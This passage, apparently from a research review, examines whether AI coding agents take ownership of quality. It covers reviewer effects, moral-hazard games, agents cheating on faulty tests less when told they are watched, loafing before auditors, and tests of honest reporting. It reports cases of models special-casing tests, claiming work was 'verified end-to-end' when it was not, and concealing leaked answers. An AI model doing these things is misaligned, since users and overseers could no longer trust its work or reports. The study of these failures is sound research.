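When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it corrected 3 of the 10 wrong ones but broke 13 of the 106 correct ones. By the formula in the previous section, a reviewer of Claude's work had to correct wrong solutions at more than ten times the rate at which it broke correct ones to help. GPT-5.5 corrected them at about two and a half times that rate. When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, it corrected 26 of the 33 wrong ones and broke 5 of the 83 correct ones, which was easily enough to help, though no pairing did better than Claude working alone.

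The harmful result barely reached statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the set-up may have encouraged it. The reviewer had to produce a complete program every time, so it never separately decided whether to intervene. In one case it replaced a working method with one that failed. Sion and April's verifier was not allowed to repair anything, partly because a verifier that repairs becomes a second builder. That rule also keeps a weak reviewer from overwriting good work.

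A reviewer that can run code may still test the wrong program. In a small trial in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 short programs. It accepted none of the 157 faulty ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones. The agent used commands in 171 reviews, all of which ended in rejection. In 168 of them, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

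Reviewers are more likely to approve faulty work when the faults are harder to catch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of 90 patches for Django. All the patches had passed the usual tests, but the researchers judged 55 wrong, mostly with the help of stronger tests. The reviewers could run code and write their own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67 per cent of the wrong patches at low effort and 45 per cent at high effort. No model accepted a smaller share at any setting.

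Such a reviewer still has some value. About 17 per cent of Django patches that pass the usual tests fail the stronger ones. If a reviewer accepted 45 per cent of these wrong patches and rejected 9 per cent of correct ones, roughly the average false-alarm rate in the study, about 9 per cent of the patches it accepted would be wrong. Its true detection rate may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the stronger test may have checked for behaviour that the issue did not require.

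*Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) found that review did not change whether patches passed hidden tests. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each wrote patches for 12 real issues, and the other model reviewed them. The model that wrote the patch then decided which comments to act on. Of 40 completed runs, four passed both before and after review, and 36 failed both times. This is weak evidence against review in general. For nine of the issues, the agents received only the issue's title, and the reviewer had one turn and no tools. Because 36 patches failed from the start, often for lack of information, a reviewer would have needed to supply most of the solution.

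### Criticism that the producer ignores

A reviewer that only points out faults depends on the producer to fix them. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using copies of the same model. In one arrangement, a planner divided up the problem, a solver answered it and a reviewer sent comments back to the solver. In the other, three equal agents discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it.

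| Measure | Separate reviewer | Shared discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticism that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Reviewer-guided repair rate | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems finally solved | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The separate reviewer was right more often, but the solver usually kept its answer, which also protected it from bad advice. The difference comes partly from the rules of the shared discussion, which made it harder to submit an answer that another agent had rejected, and not only from how the model responds to criticism. Both arrangements did better than a single agent with several attempts, which solved 78.8 per cent, but they used about 8 and 13 times as much text.

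When Yang and colleagues required the solver to acknowledge each criticism, useful criticism changed the next answer only 17.5 per cent of the time, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5 per cent. The solver could satisfy the instruction by mentioning the criticism without changing its answer. Placing the reviewer's criticism among the solver's working material raised the share solved to 86.3 per cent, although criticism still changed the next answer less often than in the original setup. These rates may not apply to code, where the solver can often test a criticism by running the program.

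Coding agents can also be too willing to accept criticism. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80 per cent of mistaken complaints, depending on the model. When the agents first recorded what they had tested, the rate fell to between 23 and 50 per cent, because they could ask for a specific failing case before changing code that worked. Simply telling agents to stand firm was a poor substitute, since one model given such rules left unfinished code unchanged after more than half of the valid bug reports.

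A reproducible failing input gives the producer a reason to act on a valid complaint and a way to reject a mistaken one, as Sion and April's builder did when the test software was faulty.

### Work that repays a separate evaluator

An engineer at Anthropic describes separating the agent that builds an application from the agent that evaluates it. Agents tended to praise their own work, even when a person could easily see that it was mediocre. A separate evaluator also tended to be generous, but the engineer found it much easier to make it sceptical than to make the builder critical of its own work.

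The evaluator needed several rounds of adjustment. Early versions found real problems, then talked themselves into approving the work anyway, and they rarely tested unusual cases. The engineer read their records for judgements he or she disagreed with and rewrote their instructions. The evaluator could try out the application in a browser.

In one comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 built a tool for making video games. Working alone, it produced a game whose characters did not respond to the controls. With a planner and an evaluator, it produced a game the engineer could play, at more than 20 times the cost. The planner had also expanded a one-sentence request into a detailed specification, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the evaluator alone.

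With the later Claude Opus 4.6, the evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model could already do reliably, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music production program, for instance, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. These are one engineer's observations, but they fit Deming's rule that inspection is worthwhile only when faults are common or costly enough. As models improve, the tasks that need a separate evaluator may shift to more ambitious ones.

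### How human reviewers change with experience

People often make the final decision about agents' code, and their standards may change as they review more of it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' proposed changes to open-source projects during 2025. Over 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. Between the first and last tenths, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent.

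The reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code. The average number fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths, and reviewers who became more approving tended to cut back the most. The typical size of the proposed changes stayed about the same. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

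Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. The median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, possibly because agents' changes were waiting in longer queues. But the agents also received updates during 2025, and if these improved their code, that would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. The researchers found that approval tracked a reviewer's experience more closely than the date, which is evidence against the updates being the cause. However, every reviewer gains experience over time, and half of them contributed 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. Counting the faults in approved changes would help show whether people had become less careful or the agents had become more reliable.

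## Whether a later check makes the producing agent less careful

Human reviewers may grow more lenient with practice, and the agents they review might become less careful. According to the factory argument, a producer takes less care when an inspector will check the work. If that holds for agents, some of the errors a reviewer catches would not have happened without the reviewer, as in the earlier example where an agent's error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent.

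A direct test would give an agent the same tasks with and without notice of a later review, and compare how thoroughly it checks its own work. No published experiment appears to have done this, so all the evidence below is indirect. In *Building to the Test*, agents that could run the supplied tests wrote no unit tests of their own, but they used the supplied tests during the work, which is different from expecting a check afterwards.

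### Why care could fall or rise

The economist Bengt Holmström, co-author of the wage model described earlier, analysed a related problem in 1982. Each member of a team chooses an effort *eᵢ* that is hard for others to observe, bears its cost *cᵢ*(*eᵢ*) alone, and receives a share *αᵢ* of the team's output *Y*. As Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, sets out the model, more effort benefits the team whenever

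∂*Y*/∂*eᵢ* > *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*),

but it benefits the member only if

*αᵢ* × ∂*Y*/∂*eᵢ* > *cᵢ*′(*eᵢ*).

The shares add up to one, so the members cannot all receive the full value of their extra effort. Suppose two people each add *e* to the output at a personal cost of *e*²/2. The team does best when both choose *e* = 1, which leaves a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each does best by choosing *e* = 0.5, and the surplus falls to 0.75.

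A reviewer changes how much the producer loses from a mistake. Suppose a check costs a worker $5, one item in ten has a fault the check would find, and the worker loses $100 when a fault reaches a customer. The check saves $10 on average, so it is worth doing. If a reviewer repairs 60 per cent of the faults without penalizing the worker, the check saves only $4 and the worker does better to skip it. But if the worker also loses $100 for every fault the reviewer finds, the check saves $10 again. Review can even make the worker more careful. If customers notice only half of the faults that reach them, and the worker loses money only on those, the check saves $5 without a reviewer and $8 with one who penalizes faults.

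Whether a reviewer makes a worker careless therefore depends on what the worker loses when the reviewer finds a fault. Juran's production departments had little to lose, because the inspector got the blame.

### A game in which checking helps another agent

Malenfant turned Holmström's model into a text game for language models. In the two-player version, each agent has a case with several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one. The game has three main steps:

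1. Each agent either answers a simple question for a reward of its own or pays to learn the unsafe option in the other agent's case.
2. An agent that paid can post an anonymous warning.
3. Each agent chooses an option in its own case, and the team earns a reward only if both choose the best safe one.

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant scripted the partner's behaviour so that the team succeeded exactly when the tested model paid for the information. The simple question was worth 0.35, the information cost *k*, and the team's success was worth 1 in total, of which the model received a share *α*. Paying was therefore in the model's own interest only if

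*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

When *k* was 0.10, the model needed at least 45 per cent of the team's reward to break even. The two agents together gained from the purchase however they split the reward, because it created a reward of 1 at a total cost of 0.45.

Each model made 3,015 choices across nine values of *k*. Three models switched close to the predicted boundary, with average errors of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid just below the boundary and always paid just above it.

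Other choices did not fit the model of a self-interested worker. Claude Fable 5 paid in 97.9 per cent of the cases where paying lowered its own reward, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 46.3 per cent. Both had answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and some of their explanations acknowledged the loss but put preventing the other agent's unsafe choice first. Opus paid in only 14.8 per cent of cases just below the boundary, so it must have paid more often when it stood to lose more, which neither self-interest nor simple generosity explains.

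Fable did not behave as generously in the full game, where its partner was also a model and the agents had to pass on and use the warnings themselves. Fable obtained the information 55.6 per cent of the time when it was free and 5.6 per cent of the time when it cost 0.15. How often a model does costly work for another agent can evidently depend heavily on the set-up.

This game states the cost of a check and the model's share of the benefit, but nobody gives a coding agent those figures in ordinary work. A model that follows the boundary has therefore shown that it can compare two numbers and act on the result. Statements about pay may matter less when they do not determine which action is best. *Artificial Effort* (2026) compared models' accuracy with and without an offer of payment and found no consistent effect. It argues that models have no effort to adjust because each query triggers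 a fixed computation. That may be reasonable for a single short answer, but an agent decides how many commands to run, and the instructions and rejections described earlier changed how many steps agents took.

### Telling an agent that someone will look

The experiment most similar to an announced review is in *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), which measured cheating. Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 short programming problems from ImpossibleBench. The tests for these problems are faulty, so an agent can pass them only by cheating. Whenever the agent cheated in the initial runs, it did so by writing code to fit the faulty test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the agent's instructions and repeated the same 60 tasks.

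| Added sentence | Tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full record and look for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work and the test results | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." | 1 |

Telling the agent that its work would be reviewed later thus made it behave better, the opposite of what the factory argument predicts. The agent passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary versions of the problems under every instruction. It therefore did not become noticeably worse at honest work, although 30 tasks could reveal only a large loss. In a second run, the recording notice again reduced cheating, with 6 cheats against 24.

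The agent may not have been responding to the prospect of being caught. The most effective sentence mentioned no observer, so the other notices may have worked partly by reminding the agent that someone would object to cheating. Ghosh also gave the agent an extra command tool and falsely described it as unrecorded and unreviewed. The agent cheated on four tasks but never used that tool to write the cheat, although an agent that was only avoiding detection would have had reason to.

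The notices also described the reviewer as someone who might object to the work, with no mention of fixing mistakes. This matches the reviewer in the worked example whose findings have bad consequences for the worker. Ghosh also did not measure how much agents checked their work, and an agent could stop cheating without checking more.

Asking for a report had a clearer effect on honesty. When Ghosh asked for a final report to the user, the agents disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats across three Claude models. Before that request, Sonnet and Claude Opus 5.5 had not mentioned it in any of their 52 cheats, though they mostly wrote no text for the user.

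Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, told some agents that nobody was observing them. Across 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2, what the agents were told about observation affected how varied their vocabulary became and how long their messages were. Neither measure shows whether an agent took more care over its arguments.

### Telling a model that others will correct it

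Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, came closer to testing a reviewer who repairs faults. They told a model that named AI auditors would evaluate its answer and correct any logical errors. The model had to find an identification code by following three linked facts through a long system log. Every prompt, including those that mentioned no auditors, contained a wrong code as a preliminary guess. They tested three models with the puzzle placed in text from three benchmarks, giving nine combinations.

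Announcing a single auditor changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In the ninth, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 98 to 25 per cent. The eight small changes are the best available evidence that a promise to correct errors does not by itself make a model careless, but GPT-5.4's drop is a serious exception. The puzzle had a single short answer, and many models started near 100 per cent, so a modest loss of care might not have affected the result.

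When there were two or more auditors, the prompt also stated that they had all agreed on the wrong code. GPT-5.4's accuracy then fell from 100 to 23 per cent with the software text and from 100 to 43 per cent with text from a general benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell to 59 per cent at worst, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did not change.

Shehata and Li describe these failures as "cognitive loafing" and compare them to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help when others are present. Every group of auditors in their study was presented as having agreed on an answer, so the design cannot separate the effect of the number of auditors from the effect of their claimed agreement. Deference to a majority would explain the results at least as well. GPT-5.4's accuracy with the software text was also higher with five auditors (37 per cent) than with two, whereas a bystander effect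 should have lowered it further. However, the mix of auditors changed along with their number.

The evidence of reduced effort comes from a second model, which rated how many of the three facts the first model cited in its reasoning. With the software text, GPT-5.4's average rating fell from 4.94 out of 5 without auditors to 3.56 with five. It still cited many of the facts it needed, so at least some of its wrong answers came from dropping a conclusion it could have reached. With the general benchmark, its rating was only 1.07 even without auditors, when every answer was right, so the rating there is a poor measure of how much reasoning the model did.

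Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, instead varied whether the agents' instructions described responsibility for reporting problems as individual or shared. Six agents handled successive steps of a supply chain, such as manufacture, inspection and freight, and could report anything that looked wrong. Arslan had predicted that shared responsibility would do more harm when more separate companies ran the chain, but found no such pattern in either of the two models tested.

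In a later, unplanned analysis, Arslan compared how much more often the agents raised an alarm when there was a defect than when there was none. Instructions that assigned responsibility individually rather than jointly increased this difference by 3.8 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 5.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the increase was 9.3 points with the most emphatic wording and close to zero with the other two. When the instructions concerned documentation instead of responsibility, the shared wording did better by almost 5 points. The effect is small and depends heavily on phrasing, so it is weak evidence that agents are less careful when others share the job.

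### When a team divides the work

In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues compared single agents with teams and found a much larger difference. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but the researchers had made it impossible to meet both targets. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

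Programs written by teams caught fewer cases, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 or less for the two other models. Another model read the records and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients or tried to fix it. All three were less common in Mythos Preview's teams.

Single agents averaged a 24.1-point advantage across the models. The researchers recalculated this advantage while controlling for the three behaviours, adding them one at a time.

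| Held constant | Remaining advantage of a single agent |
|---|---|
| None of the behaviours | 24.1 points |
| Testing the complete program | 18.4 points |
| Testing and noticing harm | 16.8 points |
| Testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours statistically account for 84 per cent of the advantage, but testing accounts for only about a quarter of it when entered first. More than half of the advantage disappears when the analysis includes attempts at repair. This suggests that the teams' main failure was not fixing problems they knew about. The analysis cannot prove that, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random, and the model that labelled them knew how each program had turned out. In a second task, building a news recommender, the same behaviours explained the gap much less well.

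An agent that leaves another agent's module alone may also be following its instructions correctly. The study compares a team with a single agent, so it does not show what happens when a reviewer checks the work of one agent that did the whole job. In the teams, neither adding reviewers nor telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety reliably closed the gap. Giving one agent responsibility for the whole program and permission to change any file did help, raising the share of cases caught to 26.4 percentage points above the ordinary team's.

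### Evidence from people

Deming's story of eleven proofreaders who relied on one another is an anecdote, and the proofreaders may have missed errors for other reasons. In Arslan's comparable study of models, an auditor afterwards tried to work out where each defect had entered the supply chain. When no agent in GPT-4.1 Mini's chains had named the right step, the auditor found it in 4.1 per cent of cases working from the agents' reports but in 60.3 per cent working from the original documents. Deleting only the line stating each agent's suspicion from the reports raised the first figure to 45.2 per cent. The auditor had relied on earlier conclusions much as Deming's later signatories did, but this result concerns the second inspector's care, not the producer's.

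Research on people who know they are being monitored gives mixed results. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, cite an experiment in which monitoring above a certain level reduced effort, and a study of call centres in which workers adjusted strategically to how closely the company monitored them.

In one experiment, 208 paid online workers wrote captions for 20 pictures, with a $1 bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 per cent. Some knew that ChatGPT would grade their captions, and the others knew that a graduate student would. The workers graded by ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time (85 seconds against 94), and were more likely to use outside tools, such as a chatbot. Their captions were 0.12 to 0.21 standard deviations worse than the other group's captions of the same length.

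The experiment does not show how people work without a judge, because everyone in it expected one. It does suggest that the judge's identity matters, since a producer may aim for what it expects that judge to reward, such as length. This could affect agents that expect a model to grade them.

Safety equipment may be a closer comparison for a reviewer who fixes mistakes, since both reduce the harm errors do. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes research that linked mandatory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which offset part of their benefit. But drivers save time by driving faster, while an agent gains nothing from skipping a check unless its training or instructions reward finishing sooner.

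### A learned habit or a response to the prompt

An agent could take less care before a review because it learned in training to rely on others, or because its prompt mentions a reviewer. Ghosh's notices changed the behaviour of an already trained model, so its behaviour depended at least partly on the prompt. Training can also produce reliance on a partner. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding as a recurring failure when several agents share one reward.

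*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports such a habit developing during training. One agent planned the solution to a mathematics problem, another carried out the reasoning, and both received the same reward for the final answer. The researchers measured an agent's contribution by making the model ignore one of that agent's messages and recording how much the next message changed. Both agents contributed substantially before training, but afterwards the reasoning agent often left its messages blank or repeated the plan. An instruction against trivial replies narrowed the gap between the agents' contributions but did not restore the reasoning agent's original influence, which suggests that part of the behaviour had become a habit.

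Along with the shared reward, the training method contributed to the problem because it divided each attempt's update by its number of turns. A turn in a two-turn attempt therefore counted three times as much as one in a six-turn attempt. Attempts with an idle agent tended to be shorter, so training favoured them even when they earned the same reward as longer ones. Removing the division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

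Training with a checker does not always make the producing agent less careful. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a small Qwen model to solve problems with a verifier that criticised each attempt. The model's first answers improved, even though the reward depended only on the final answer after revision and the model could have learned to submit careless first answers and wait for comments. Its accuracy when tested without a verifier rose from 36.7 to 47.7 per cent on hard problems and from 10.7 to 14.7 per cent on the hardest. The same amount of further training without a verifier brought no gain.

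The verifier may have been too weak to rely on. On the hardest problems, the trained model's accuracy rose from 14.7 per cent on its first answers to 27.3 per cent after the last revision. On net, revision corrected about 15 per cent of the wrong first answers, so the model kept about 85 per cent of the incentive it would have had without help to get the first answer right. If a verifier helped correct 90 per cent, only a tenth of that incentive would remain, and training might have a different effect. First-answer accuracy is also only an indirect measure of how carefully a model checks its work.

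To test whether a model checks its work less because of a trained habit or because of its current prompt, researchers could train two copies on the same tasks, one with a reviewer that repairs its mistakes before grading and one without. They could then compare how much each copy checks its own work when the prompt announces a review, rules one out or doesn't mention one. If the first copy had learned a general habit of relying on others, it would check less than the second under all three prompts. If the current prompt were the cause, both copies would check less whenever it announced a review. The first copy might also have learned to check less only when it expects a reviewer, in which case the copies would differ mainly when the prompt announces one.

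## How to measure an agent's ownership of quality

An agent's pass rate does not show how carefully it checked its work. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks correctly. The first gets 60 right on its initial attempt, finds errors in 25 of the other 40, fixes 20 of those and tells the user about the five it could not fix. The second gets 80 right on its initial attempt, never checks its work and reports all 100 as finished. Their pass rates are equal, although only the first agent did what ownership requires.

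A third agent might also score 80 per cent by rerunning the visible tests until they pass, if the final grader covers the same requirements as those tests. To tell the three agents apart, researchers need a record of what each one did before it finished, and they need to test whether it does the same when the grader is removed.

### A measurement for each part

| Part of ownership | Measurement | How an agent could score well without it |
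|---|---|---|
| Starts a check unprompted | Share of first complete solutions that the agent runs and inspects without an instruction to do so | Running a trivial command |
| Aims the check at the request | Share of the user's requirements for which one of the agent's checks would expose a violation | Checking only the kinds of requirement the researchers listed |
| Repairs what it finds | Detection rate, and share of detected errors repaired | Making errors that are easy to find |
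| Reports the rest truthfully | Share of known remaining faults that the final message mentions, and share of its claims that the record supports | Warning the user about everything |
| Behaves the same with no checker | Change in the other measures when the checker is removed | Suspecting a checker in every condition |

The first measurement needs a strict definition of a check, because agents check almost every solution if listing a directory counts as one. The second takes the most preparation. Researchers list the requirements in advance, including any that the official tests omit, then change a copy of the correct program so that it violates only one of them. For the shop that accepts returns within 30 days of delivery, one copy would count the days from the order instead. If the agent's tests pass on both the correct program and this copy, the tests do not cover that requirement.

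Rerunning saved tests on such copies is easy, but one-off commands are harder to score because someone has to judge whether the agent would have recognised the wrong output.

Repair is also less clear-cut as a measure, because some users would prefer a model that leaves their script alone. Anthropic describes a test in which a model had to analyse data with an existing script. Two of 42 people in the data had no recorded age, and the script counted them as zero years old. Claude Opus 4.8 corrected the script's average, explained that this went slightly beyond the request and told the user how to undo it. Claude Mythos 5 kept the zeros as the script's "convention", but warned that they pulled the results down and offered a one-line fix. Both models found and disclosed the fault, and they differed only in whether they repaired it. A single score for "handled the fault well" would hide that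 difference.

### The agent's report as an instrument

Users often see only an agent's closing message, so researchers should test how accurately that message reports faults. It can omit faults that exist or report faults that don't. An omission is misleading if the agent saw a test fail and left it out, but if the agent never found the fault, the message may have been sincere and the problem was in the agent's checks.

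An agent's claims about its checks are the easiest to verify, since the record contains every command. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) recounts an example from Anthropic's everyday use of a near-final model. After rebuilding a workflow for revenue data, the model told the user the change was "verified end-to-end." It had run several checks on the code but never the workflow itself, which failed as soon as the user ran it. Another time, the model reported that errors had not changed after a software release, but it had looked at only one type of error while about 77,000 of another type accumulated.

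Anthropic has a more systematic test of whether models summarise a failing coding session truthfully. A model receives the record of a session with clear problems, such as failing tests, missing features, or unapproved design decisions. The next message asks for a status report or a description of the proposed change. In some versions the message includes flattery ("Looks like you did a great job!"), but it never asks whether anything went wrong. The model fails if it does not volunteer the problems.

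| Model | Summaries that left out the problems |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 27.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 6.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% |

The figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's May 2026 system card. The others are Digital Applied's readings of a chart in the June card. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model, so a gap of one or two points between models probably means little. The fall from more than half to about one in twenty is far too large to dismiss.

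Several features of the test limit what it can show about ownership. The model summarises a session that another model produced, so it has no work of its own to defend. Anthropic chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user, which makes the test harder than an average session. The sessions are also shorter than those in which Anthropic sees this failure in real use, though the company expects models to rank in the same order there. Because every session contains a problem, a model that complained about every piece of work would get a perfect score, so the test also needs successful sessions.

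The test is not listed in the contents of Anthropic's later cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. These cards rely more on an automated audit, in which one model puts another through many invented scenarios and a third model scores the behaviour. By that measure, Opus 5 was much better than its predecessors at disclosing its own bad or lazy work. It sometimes overdid this, making confessions that Anthropic called over-dramatic or distracting. In September, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

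A model that does well on one measure of honesty may not do well on another. Opus 5 had good audit results on disclosure, but Anthropic separately tested how often models used answers that had leaked into their coding environment and didn't tell the user. Opus 5 did this significantly more often than Mythos 5.1.

### Volunteering a fault and admitting it when asked

A model may fail to report a fault on its own but still admit it when the user asks. Anthropic's June card describes a test of both behaviors, using problems that required read-only access to the company's internal systems. The researchers deliberately made the access controls weak so that the model could easily come across the answer in a place it was not supposed to use. They recorded whether the model mentioned this in its final summary and whether it admitted it when asked a follow-up question.

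Claude models confessed after the follow-up in the vast majority of cases. Only Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 disclosed the leak without being told to report such things. Even when told to, Mythos 5 didn't disclose it in about 25 per cent of the cases where it had seen leaked information. Calling the use of leaked answers "cheating" made all the models less likely to mention it, so researchers who use that word in instructions when measuring honesty may make the reports less honest.

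OpenAI has trained a model to answer such follow-up questions. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 Thinking give its normal answer and then, on request, a "confession" describing where it had and had not followed its instructions. In training, they rewarded the confession only for honesty, and its content did not affect the reward for the answer.

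Confessions should be rewarded separately from task performance because a single combined reward could teach an agent to hide its shortcuts. Suppose an agent passes its tests by a shortcut and earns 1 point. If it would lose that point by admitting the shortcut, training would favour silence. With separate rewards, it keeps the point and earns more by confessing. The method still assumes that telling the truth is an easier way to satisfy the judge of confessions than inventing a plausible cover story. The researchers found some support for this assumption, mainly for blatant misbehaviour, and training improved the model's honesty only modestly.

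Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all cases on average. This figure is easy to mistake for the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed, which also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If it misbehaved in 20 per cent of cases, it concealed or overlooked 22 per cent of its misbehaviour, but if it misbehaved in only 5 per cent, that share would be 88 per cent.

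A confession can include only the faults that the model recognises, so it cannot replace checking the work. It is also given on request, whereas an agent that takes ownership of quality tells the user about faults without being asked. Researchers should save the agent's final report before asking for a confession. Comparing the two would then show how many known faults the agent left out of its report.

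### An experiment that separates the explanations

The measurements become more useful when researchers vary the agent's circumstances. The simplest design has four conditions. The agent either can or cannot run visible tests, and its instructions either do or do not announce a later review. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Choose about 200 tasks with written requirements. Prepare held-out tests for all the requirements and visible tests for about 70 per cent of them.
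2. Give the agent every task in all four conditions, several times each, with the same software and budget.
3. Save the agent's first complete solution and the version it submits.
4. Run the held-out tests on both versions before any reviewer sees the work.
5. Compare the agent's final message with its record and the test results.

Scoring before the review is essential, because a reviewer's repairs could hide the carelessness that the experiment is looking for.

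The announcement should describe a reviewer who fixes mistakes, for example, "A colleague will review your work after you submit it and correct any remaining faults." Ghosh's notices, which described someone looking for cheating, would test a different idea. The other conditions should include an irrelevant sentence of similar length, such as one about where the work will be stored, so that the prompts differ mainly in whether they mention the review.

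The results could take several forms.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| With a review announced, the agent's checks cover less, its detection rate falls and its submitted work fails more held-out tests | Lost ownership: the agent leaves faults for the reviewer |
| With visible tests, the agent checks the other requirements less and gets more of them wrong | Lost ownership: the tests have taken the place of the request |
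| Coverage, detection and truthful reporting are high and nearly equal in all four conditions | Ownership, at least on these tasks |
| Detection is low in all four conditions, and a direct order to check every requirement does not raise it | Lack of skill |
| Detection is low in all four conditions, but a direct order raises it substantially | Skill that the agent does not use unprompted |
| The agent checks better when a review is announced | Work aimed at the reviewer's verdict |
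| The agent checks less, but detection and held-out results stay the same | Removal of redundant checks |

An agent that cannot find its errors and one that doesn't try will both have a low detection rate in all four main conditions. Distinguishing them requires a fifth condition, in which the agent is directly ordered to check its work, though a small sample of tasks may be enough for it.

The second pattern also needs careful interpretation, because visible tests can reduce the total number of faults while displacing other checks. If they prevent 20 faults in the tested requirements and cause 5 in the others, the user is better off with them, but the agent's own checking is still less complete when somebody supplies the tests. Researchers would see this only by scoring the two groups of requirements separately.

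Detection rates are also hard to compare because an agent that expects a review might write its first solution more carelessly. Its errors would then include more obvious ones, and its detection rate could rise even though it was taking less care. To rule this out, researchers could start some runs from an identical finished solution with a seeded fault, so that every condition has the same errors to find. But the agent would then be dealing with somebody else's work, as in Anthropic's summary test, so neither version of the experiment is sufficient alone.

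### How many runs the experiment needs

Suppose the agent normally detects 61 per cent of its incorrect candidates, close to the average that Luo and colleagues found, and the researchers want to be able to notice a fall to 51 per cent. The usual approximation for the number of incorrect candidates in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₁* − *p₂*)².

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference where there is none, and 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real one. With 0.61 and 0.51, the formula gives

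*n* = 7.84 × (0.2379 + 0.2499) / 0.01 ≈ 380.

Only incorrect candidates count towards this number. If 32 per cent of first solutions are correct, as in the study by Luo and colleagues, collecting 380 incorrect ones takes about 560 runs per condition. If a model gets 90 per cent right, it takes about 3,800 runs. Researchers studying a strong model therefore need harder tasks or seeded faults.

The number rises further if several runs share a task, because a fault that is hard to find in one run will often be hard to find in the next. The sample has to grow by a factor of

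1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of incorrect candidates per task and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With four per task and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9 and the requirement becomes about 730 per condition. Using the same tasks in every condition recovers part of this loss, since a hard task then affects all the conditions alike.

The pass rate would be a much less sensitive measure. In every 100 runs, 68 first solutions are incorrect, so if the detection rate falls by ten points, the agent misses about seven more errors. It would have repaired only about half of those, so its final pass rate falls by 3.4 points. An experiment would need about 3,300 runs per condition to detect that fall, from 57 to 53.6 per cent, nearly six times as many as it would need to compare detection rates.

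Showing ownership takes more data than showing its loss. A study that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one, so researchers who want to claim that an agent is equally careful in two conditions have to say how large a difference they would tolerate. A standard equivalence test with the same power needs about 1,600 incorrect candidates per condition to show that detection differs by less than 5 points.

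### Tests that mislabel the work

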